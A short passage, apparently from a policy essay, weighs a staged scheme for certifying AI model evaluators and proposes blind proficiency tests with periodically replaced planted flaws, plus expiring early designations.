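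This addresses the worry about small firms well and the worry about immature methods in part. It avoids making a weak method compulsory, but the first stage relies largely on qualifications and paperwork, which are weak evidence of whether an evaluator would have found the fault in the altered dose assistant. The later stages depend on validation research that still needs funding. Without that funding, the first stage could become permanent, and clients might trust the designation more than they should.

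Blind proficiency tests would reduce both problems. An examiner can replace the planted flaws every few months without changing the rules, so evaluators would have to keep up with new models. The tests would also help an unknown firm prove itself against famous competitors, which is difficult while clients rely on reputation. States could make every early designation expire after two or three years unless the holder had passed such tests. The deadline would give states a reason to have the tests ready in time.
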